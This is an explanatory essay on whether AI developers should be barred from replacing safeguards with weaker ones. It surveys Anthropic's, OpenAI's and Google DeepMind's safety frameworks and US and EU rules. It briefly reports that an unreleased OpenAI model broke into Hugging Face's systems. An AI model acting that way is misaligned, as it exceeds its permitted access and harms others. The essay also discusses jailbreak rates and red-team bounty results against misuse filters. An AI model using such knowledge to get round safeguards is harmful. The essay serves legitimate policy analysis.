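# Ratchet rules for AI safeguards: should a developer be barred from replacing a safeguard with a less effective one?

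## What a ratchet rule for safeguards is

A ratchet rule for AI safeguards allows a developer to keep or strengthen a safeguard, but not to replace it with a less effective one. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction. It is also called a "no-backsliding rule". Nuclear, environmental and medical regulators have far more experience with such rules than anyone in AI.

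A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. A misuse filter checks requests and answers and blocks those that would help someone build a chemical weapon, for example. Access controls limit who can use the system, monitoring looks for signs of abuse, and security controls protect the trained model from theft. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards against misuse into system safeguards, which stop users who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft is also a safeguard, but these categories don't cover it.

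In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation, lists twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies include measures against the misuse of deployed models and provide for changes to the policy itself.

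### Why developers replace safeguards

Developers replace safeguards because the old ones cost too much, block too many harmless requests or fail against new attacks, or because someone has found a better technique. All four reasons played a part when Anthropic replaced its main misuse filter. The original filter, called Constitutional Classifiers, consisted of AI models trained to recognise content forbidden by a written set of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's protections) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Later testing revealed two families of attack that it handled badly.

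The engineers first built a filter that checks the request and the answer together. It cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing than the old one. To reduce this, they added a simpler screen that passed only suspicious conversations to the filter, and later a check on the model's internal activity that needed even less computing than the screen. The finished system increases computing by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours in total testing it and found one serious flaw. The developer reported these figures about its own product, and the tests covered only weapons-related questions.

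A ratchet rule permits such a replacement if the new filter is no weaker. The rule matters when the cheaper option might protect less. Suppose a developer runs a misuse filter that misses 4% of harmful requests and is considering a cheaper one. Early tests can't settle whether the candidate misses 2% or 8%. If the system receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, the current filter lets 400 through, and the candidate would let through either 200 or 800. The simplest ratchet rule allows the swap if the true figure is 2% and forbids it if it is 8%. Turning this into a working rule requires six choices, each of which can change whether the swap is allowed.

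### Six choices that define the rule

The baseline is the safeguard, or the level of protection, that the rule compares a replacement with. A fixed floor is a baseline that is set once and does not rise when the safeguards improve. If the developer promised at launch never to miss more than 10% of harmful requests, the candidate passes whichever figure is true. A moving floor rises whenever the safeguards improve, so it now stands at 4%, and the candidate passes only if it misses 2%. Once the candidate is in place and has proved to miss 2%, the moving floor also bars the developer from returning to the old filter, even if the new one annoys customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains wording of both kinds.

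Next comes the thing compared, which can be one control, the whole set of controls or the risk that remains after all of them. Filters seldom work alone. In a plan from 2024, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers: access controls, filters that act in real time, slower monitoring, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks. Suppose the invented developer has a second check that stops half of whatever the filter misses, so that 2% of harmful requests get past both. It installs the candidate and spends the savings on improving the second check, which now stops 80%. Even if the candidate misses 8%, only 1.6% of harmful requests now get past both. A rule about single controls forbids this swap and a rule about the whole set allows it. (The sum assumes that the second check copes equally well with whatever each filter misses, and someone would have to test that.)

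A rule about the resulting risk also takes into account how many harmful requests the system receives. Suppose the old filter misses 4% of 10,000 harmful requests a month, letting through 400. If the developer restricts the system to customers it has vetted and harmful requests fall to 3,000, a candidate that misses 8% lets through 240. Anthropic calls this sort of vetting a "compensating control" when a partner needs looser filters for its work and the company examines the partner more closely in exchange.

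The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's new filter, reports what happened when people attacked successive versions. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The expensive version, which reads request and answer together, had 2 such flaws in 226,000 attempts, and a cheaper two-stage version had 5 in 569,000. Both rates are about 0.009 flaws per thousand attempts. The cheaper version did worse on time, since attackers took 33 hours on average to find a serious flaw in it and longer in the expensive one. But attackers in the bounty programme found one method that worked for all eight questions on the expensive version and none that did so on the cheaper one, although experts outside the programme eventually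 found some. With counts of only 2 and 5, the ranking may also depend on luck. The ranking of the invented filters could depend on the measure too, for instance if the candidate missed 8% of all harmful requests but only 1% of those about weapons.

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a replacement is, or is not, weaker, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear, as it is for the candidate. The old filter therefore stays if the developer has to show that the candidate is no weaker, but the candidate replaces it if a regulator has to show that it is weaker. A rule can soften the standard with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that a test will still count as "no worse". The old filter misses 4%, so with a margin of one percentage point, a replacement that misses up to 5% passes. That helps a filter whose true figure is 4.5%, but it does not settle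 the case of the candidate, which may miss either 2% or 8%. Admitting the candidate on either figure would require a margin of four points, which means accepting up to twice as many misses.

Exceptions matter most in emergencies. Suppose attackers publish a trick that makes the current filter miss 30% of harmful requests. If the rule requires testing before any replacement, the developer has to keep using the broken filter until the tests are done. An emergency exception would let the developer install the replacement immediately and test it afterwards. A rule might also make exceptions for small trials, trusted users or short periods, and Anthropic holds lasting changes to a stricter standard than temporary ones. Loose drafting is a risk, because a "temporary" filter that misses 8% of harmful requests can stay for years if the rule sets no end date.

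Finally, someone has to decide whether the new safeguard is less effective. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on the company's risk assessments. In certain cases its board and an oversight trust must also approve. A rule could give the decision to an outside auditor or a regulator instead. When the evidence is as thin as it is for the candidate, the outcome may depend on who decides. The team that pays the computing bill has a reason to believe in the 2%, while a regulator who would be blamed for an attack and gains nothing from the savings has a reason to fear the 8%. The regulator would probably also depend on the developer for the test results.

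### Three things that people call weakening

A ratchet rule is written for the case where a developer weakens a safeguard already in use. For example, replacing the filter that misses 4% with one that misses 8% reduces protection on the day of the change.

Withdrawing a promise of a future safeguard is different, because it leaves current protection unchanged. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped a pledge the company had held to since 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the pledge as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in practice this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's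 reason for the change, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the argument that followed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which other people relied. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible scaling policy v3*, defended the change, noting that the company had always been able to revise its policy. A ban on weaker replacements would not have applied to the decision, because it did not involve replacing a safeguard. Anyone who wants a ratchet rule to cover promises would have to include them explicitly and specify how firm a statement must be to count as one. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives public safety goals that the company has either completed or "meaningfully modified", and it presents these as goals, with target dates and stated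 levels of confidence.

Some changes are hard to classify as changes to a promise or to a safeguard in use. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that one of its security standards covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders. The change weakened the standard, but Anthropic could have made it without removing any controls.

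Protection can also decline even if the developer leaves a safeguard unchanged. The AI Security Institute warns that safeguards that are robust enough at launch may not remain so as new jailbreaks develop, so it recommends regular reassessment. Suppose the current filter misses 4% of harmful requests in January and 12% in December, because attackers have learned how to evade it. Or suppose it still misses 4%, but the model behind it has become much better at biology, so each miss could do more damage. A rule that covers only replacements does not apply in either case.

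The decline also complicates the choice of baseline. By December, a candidate that misses 8% is stronger than the old filter as it now performs, but weaker than the old filter was when it missed 4%. The developer may install the candidate if the baseline is the old filter's current performance, but has to find something better if the baseline is the level of protection once reached, because neither filter meets it.

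### Three positions, and the difficulty they share

Some people would forbid a developer to replace any safeguard with a weaker one, however much the change saves. Others would decide case by case, weighing the loss of protection against lower costs, greater usefulness or better safety elsewhere. A middle position is to allow a replacement if the developer shows that the new safeguard protects at least as well as the old one (an equivalence test), or if the change falls under an exception listed in advance.

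If everyone knew that the candidate missed 8% of harmful requests, all three positions would be easy to apply. But the developer knows only that it misses either 2% or 8%. The candidate is an untested alternative, meaning that nobody has measured it well enough to compare it with the baseline. Someone judging on the merits can at least estimate how likely each figure is. If there is more than a two-in-three chance that the candidate misses 2%, it lets through fewer harmful requests on average than the current filter does.

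A rule against weaker replacements needs a default for cases where nobody knows which filter is weaker. Suppose the current filter misses 4% of 10,000 harmful requests a month. If the rule keeps that filter until someone shows the candidate is no weaker, and the candidate would miss only 2%, then 200 requests get through each month that the candidate would have stopped. If the rule allows the candidate until someone shows it is weaker, and it misses 8%, an extra 400 get through each month. The developer can run more tests, but one of the two filters has to run in the meantime, and serious flaws may be so rare that the tests are inconclusive.

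## What AI developers and laws now say about weakening a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, and the European Union, California and New York now have rules about such frameworks. None of these documents flatly forbids developers from replacing a safeguard with a weaker one. Anthropic comes closest, with a promise about the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

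### Anthropic's promise about its filters

The promise appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. That version still seems to have been current in mid-November, when Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report.

Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The package consists of misuse filters, access controls that exempt trusted users from the filters, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic says the filters will be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it has since replaced. It adds that "specifics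 may change, but we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

The wording about the initial classifiers sets a fixed floor at the original filter's performance. The phrase "equally or more robust measures over time" is less clear. It could mean measures at least as robust as the package listed just before it, which would be another fixed floor, or at least as robust as whatever Anthropic has in place at the time, which would be a moving floor.

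The difference between a fixed and a moving floor matters once filters improve. In Anthropic's tests, the original filter let 4.4% of jailbreaks through. Suppose the company now runs a filter that lets 1% through and is considering a cheaper one that lets 3% through. A fixed floor would allow the switch because the cheaper filter still beats the original, but a moving floor would forbid it because the cheaper filter lets through three times as many jailbreaks as the current one.

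A footnote weakens both readings. In it, Anthropic describes the table column containing the promise as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans". The fuller rule on changes is in the part of the policy about Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe its models' dangers and the safeguards against them. After describing a safeguard in a report, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

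This rule might allow the swap from 1% to 3%. Anthropic would have to report it and try to keep the overall risk from rising significantly, perhaps by improving another safeguard. But the rule permits a modest increase in risk, and also a large one if the company tried hard to prevent it. The sentence about lasting changes does not cover temporary ones, although Anthropic must still report the noteworthy ones and discuss how they affected risk. The same document therefore supports banning the swap, allowing it, or allowing it with a duty to explain.

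Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" the ASL-3 package for a more dangerous class of systems, those that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. The protections must cover a wider range of uses, but their minimum strength stays the same. For the industry as a whole, the company recommends stronger safeguards that even well-funded teams could not reliably get round, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations alone.

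### Who decides what counts as robust

Anthropic does not define "robust" in the policy. Tests of its newer filters showed that whether one safeguard is more robust than another can depend on the measure. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final say on risk assessments with the chief executive, is also responsible for interpreting the policy.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated system for attacking its own filters and had compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The aim was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, and Anthropic judged that it had met this goal ahead of its January 2027 target. The system could help compare an old filter with a new one, since it can run the same attacks on both. It also means that more of the evidence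 comes from the company whose filters are being tested.

The policy gives outsiders a limited role. It requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and has redactions that would keep readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. The company's oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their disagreements, but they can't block a decision.

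One such disagreement is already public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The review covered research automation, not filters, so it does not test the promise about robustness, but it does show how much a judgment near a threshold can depend on access to unpublished figures.

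About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it might catch a failure to report a weaker filter but would not assess whether the filter was too weak. Staff may be better placed to notice that, since at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports. Anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach anonymously.

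Anthropic can also change the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. If the board agreed, the company could therefore delete the words "equally or more robust", publish the new text, and install a weaker filter the same day without breaking its policy.

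### How the policy has changed since 2023

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, and all of them included some way to relax the requirements. The first, in September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 and 2025 versions had a broader exception, under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky later cited this long-standing exception when defending the 2026 revision.

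The changelog in Anthropic's policy records in some detail what the company relaxed. In October 2024 it replaced lists of particular ASL-3 safeguards with general standards, so that it could adapt the safeguards more easily. It stopped treating an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protection, and treated it instead as a reason for further tests. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said it had just completed a round three days late, and argued that a quarterly schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

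In that revision, Anthropic removed a commitment from ASL-2, the standard already in force for its models. The commitment was to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, and against attacks carried out at scale. Anthropic explained that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. The changelog shows that a requirement ended, but not that anyone switched off a control. Still, a moving floor that covered written standards would have blocked the removal, or at least required Anthropic to show that the remaining protection was as good.

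The March 2025 revision dropped a commitment to prepare the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its definition of insider threats, so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Its main fear about biological weapons was that many users would get past the filters, which it said a widely shared jailbreak would make possible more easily than the theft of a model. It also thought that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model, so the company lowered a standard that it had promised but not yet put to use. A ratchet rule limited to safeguards in operation would not have covered the change.

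The February 2026 revision went furthest, dropping the pledge to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic attributes this separation to a collective action problem: if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in the introduction that this situation "has not yet arisen".

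Apart from the distillation commitment of 2024, most of the weakening since 2023 has affected tests, thresholds and promises about the future rather than protections already in use. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 package, but it no longer lists required controls for future systems, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". Comparing texts cannot show whether each filter or security control works as well as it once did.

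Later revisions in 2026 strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April the company gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. In July it restricted the complete Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees; previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to them. It also clarified that AI tools would not cross the threshold for automated research if they only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers these changes and a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A rule against weakening the policy as a whole would require someone to decide whether the trust's added powers make up for fewer employees having access to the complete reports.

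The company has also adopted a mild ratchet for its promises. It says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It can still lower a goal because it has changed its mind about what reduces risk, and outsiders would often struggle to tell which motive was behind the change.

### A floor that competitors can raise

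The old exception allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements to match those of careless rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments about competitors, and the current version of that appendix includes three scenarios in which Anthropic's requirements would rise instead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt something similar at comparable or lower cost, it commits to making "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". For example, if a rival's filter misses 2% of harmful requests while Anthropic's misses 4%, Anthropic has to try to match it, provided the rival's method would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it tries, and the commitment does not apply if the method would cost it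 much more.

A firmer commitment applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay development and deployment until it can. The comparison is between whole sets of safeguards, so one weaker filter would be acceptable if other controls made up for it. The commitment would not apply if even one of these competitors could not make such an argument.

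Anthropic's pledge to pause now applies only when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

These commitments became practically relevant in November 2026. As Zinner reports, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether Anthropic already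 has such a model or is about to have one. Even if it does, the commitments to delay also depend on strong or clear evidence about its competitors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors it was considering a further update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

The appendix specifies when Anthropic should improve its safeguards, but it doesn't require Anthropic to keep an improvement after the competitor that prompted it has dropped its own, so it is not quite a ratchet. That requirement would have to come from the promise of "equally or more robust measures over time", if the promise sets a minimum that rises with each improvement.

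### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, contains a clause much like the one Anthropic has given up. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm at each. If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

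Suppose OpenAI's filter misses 4% of harmful requests and a rival releases an equally capable system whose filter misses 20%. OpenAI might then accept a filter that misses 15%. It might argue that this adds little danger, because its filter would still be better than the rival's and people intent on harm could already use the rival's system. The public would see the change, and the rival's performance would limit how far OpenAI could weaken its filter. But if an even less careful developer came along, OpenAI could weaken it further.

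The clause applies to the level of protection that OpenAI requires, so the company can replace a filter that exceeds that level with a less effective one that still meets it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leadership, which decides. They compare the safeguards with the required level, and they don't have to consider whether last year's were better.

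OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI was also assessing the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model called Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and applying tougher safeguards during training. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1. Its *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards.

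So far, OpenAI has mostly been adding protection. It may face a harder decision later because of the computing this protection uses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing, close to that of Anthropic's original filter. If OpenAI's engineers propose a form of monitoring next year that uses less computing, a moving floor would require it to be at least as good as the 2026 version, while the 2025 framework would require only that it be sufficient. Nobody outside the company knows yet which approach the new text will take.

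Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, is even looser about changes to safeguards. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body reviews the safety case before general release. The company expects to update safeguards after release as it learns more, but it does not promise that the new ones will be as effective as the old ones. It also warns that whether it follows the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections, but it does not set conditions like OpenAI's.

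### What the laws require

GovAI describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A promise in a voluntary policy could matter much more if a law required the company to keep it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

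A developer might replace a filter that misses 4% of harmful requests with one that misses 8%. If its framework promises filters "appropriate to the risk", the developer may be able to make the swap without changing the framework, and so without having to justify a change to it. If the framework promises never to miss more than 5%, the swap breaks the law. But the developer can raise the figure to 10% first, install the filter, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The law does not require those reasons to be good. A vague framework therefore exposes a developer to less legal risk than a precise one, which gives companies a motive to leave their most specific promises out of their frameworks.

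Anthropic explains in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised the company for creating a weaker framework of this kind, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz relays the complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with a reply from Amodei to Calvin's wider list of criticisms. If the complaint is right, the promise of "equally or more robust measures" may lie outside the document that California enforces. SB 53 could still apply, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that quietly weakened its filters while still advertising the promise could violate that ban.

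New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a minimum standard that no company could change, though it too would have fallen short of a ratchet, because a developer could weaken a safeguard and still keep the risk reasonable. The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and explain material changes.

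These state rules may not last. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override much of the states' AI legislation.

European law requires more of developers. The AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A signatory must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk meets them. It must also keep its framework up to date and at least state of the art, record how and why it changed each version, and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

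The Code would permit the swap from 4% to 8% if the remaining risk were still acceptable. The developer would have to be ready to defend that conclusion to a regulator, and could not do so merely by pointing to less careful competitors. The reference to the state of the art acts as a minimum standard that rises as the whole field improves. It might stop a developer from falling behind common practice, but a company far ahead of the others could drop back to their level.

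The Code comes nearest to an equivalence test in its security provisions. It lists controls against model theft, and a signatory that departs from the list must adopt alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Alternatives are measured against the objectives of the listed controls, so a developer that had gone beyond the list could return to it. The developer must also count insiders among the threats its security is meant to withstand, which limits how far it could go in the direction Anthropic took in May 2025. The Code's opening principles encourage more efficient methods if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior" results. That passage offers recognition to developers that demonstrate such results but imposes no general duty to do so.

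California and New York require a developer to disclose a change and give reasons for it. The EU Code requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and asks for equivalent alternatives only where a developer departs from the listed security controls. The table compares these rules with the companies' own on the six choices that define a ratchet rule.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
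|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Original filter (fixed floor); possibly current protection (moving floor) | Standard for each capability level, which may fall if a rival is less careful | What the safety case needs at each capability level | Developer's own risk criteria and the state of the art | Developer's own published framework |
| **Thing compared** | Filters, the wider package, and overall risk | Protection in each area of capability, and overall risk | Risk that remains after all safeguards | Remaining risk; for listed security controls, their objectives | Conduct with the framework's wording |
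| **Measure** | "Robustness", undefined | Risk of severe harm | Risk of severe harm | Criteria that the developer sets | None |
| **Burden of proof** | Company satisfies itself, and reports noteworthy changes | Company confirms the rival's release and judges the effect on risk | Company makes a safety case to its own reviewers | Developer justifies its conclusion to the AI Office | Developer gives reasons for changes; the state proves a violation |
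| **Exceptions** | Temporary changes; trusted users | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | May depend on what other developers do | Alternative security controls with the same objectives | None needed, since weakening is allowed |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board for changes to the policy | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal review bodies | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Developer; the state enforces |

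## The case for forbidding weaker replacements

People who would forbid weaker replacements can accept that some such replacements would be harmless. They object to letting a developer decide whether a new safeguard is good enough just when the old one has become expensive or annoying. Their case draws on economics, the study of accidents and how AI companies have handled their promises so far. Most of the AI evidence is about promises, so it only indirectly supports a ban on weakening safeguards already in use.

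### Why a sincere plan may not be credible

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott asked why a government with good intentions might fail to carry out its own best plan. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But people can see that once the houses are up, dams will be worth their cost and a sensible government will build them. So people build houses, and the government pays for the dams. The government was sincere and learned nothing new, but its plan failed because everyone could see that it would later have a good reason to abandon it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government may do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best action at each moment.

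A developer with a costly filter is in a similar position. Suppose it tells a government that its new model is safe to release because the filter misses only 4% of harmful requests, and it intends to keep the filter. The government agrees not to restrict the model. A year later, the filter is still adding a fifth to computing costs, no attack has happened, and a cheaper filter that might miss 8% is available. The developer already has the government's consent, so it has much less to gain from keeping the old filter. The officials could have foreseen this, so they had little reason to trust the plan. A rule that the developer couldn't change by itself would have made the plan believable, and the developer might have welcomed it for that reason.

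The argument holds only if the developer pays for the safeguard, other people suffer most of the harm from an attack, and those people have to act before they can see whether the developer will keep its word. All three conditions seem true of filters that guard against biological weapons.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would easily discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, according to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They thought the investors behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

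Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic was less tightly bound than Odysseus, because its board could change the policy. When the board did so, one member contrasted the more flexible new approach with tying the company to the mast, Semafor reported. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that fear of public anger was supposed to keep companies from breaking their commitments. In this case, it did not stop Anthropic from changing the policy.

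One objection is that people also abandon plans because they have learned something. The government in the flood plain example learned nothing, but a developer might discover that its expensive filter stops hardly any real attacks. A strict ban would treat both cases alike. Habryka himself calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, though he thinks people should hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Supporters of a ban can answer that outsiders cannot reliably tell a real discovery from a convenient one. That is a good reason to make the developer prove its discovery, but it gives less support to forbidding the change after the developer has done so.

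A binding rule can also shift pressure onto the assessments used to apply it. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy, under which the prospect of a forced slowdown created "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Under a ratchet rule, the pressure would fall on the tests that compare safeguards, because a team barred from installing a weaker filter has a strong motive to find a test on which its preferred filter doesn't look weaker.

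Even a promise that a company can revise may have some force. In its account of the revision, *Responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic says it had hoped the earlier policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so speed up work on them. The new policy relies more on public goals. Mowshowitz agrees that goals help, but he worries that the company will invest too little in precautions if it no longer has to stop when they aren't ready. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at serious cost to itself.

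### How small concessions add up

Time inconsistency explains why a developer might abandon a safeguard in a single decision. Research on accidents suggests that an organisation can also lose protection gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives its staff more work than they can handle, and crossing the third causes accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid exhaustion, and both efforts move the organisation towards accidents. People notice the financial and workload boundaries every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary lies until they have crossed it.

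The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a process of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to the joints' rubber seals in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but they analysed it and decided the seals still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. As later flights came back with more damage, they accepted more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable to people who had accepted the one before.

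A misuse filter invites the same kind of drift. The developer sees what the filter costs to run and hears customers complain about false alarms, but nobody sees the attacks it has deterred. Someone approving a small reduction in protection will naturally compare it with last month's level. Under a moving floor, they must compare it with the best level the developer has reached, which rules out even the first in a series of small reductions.

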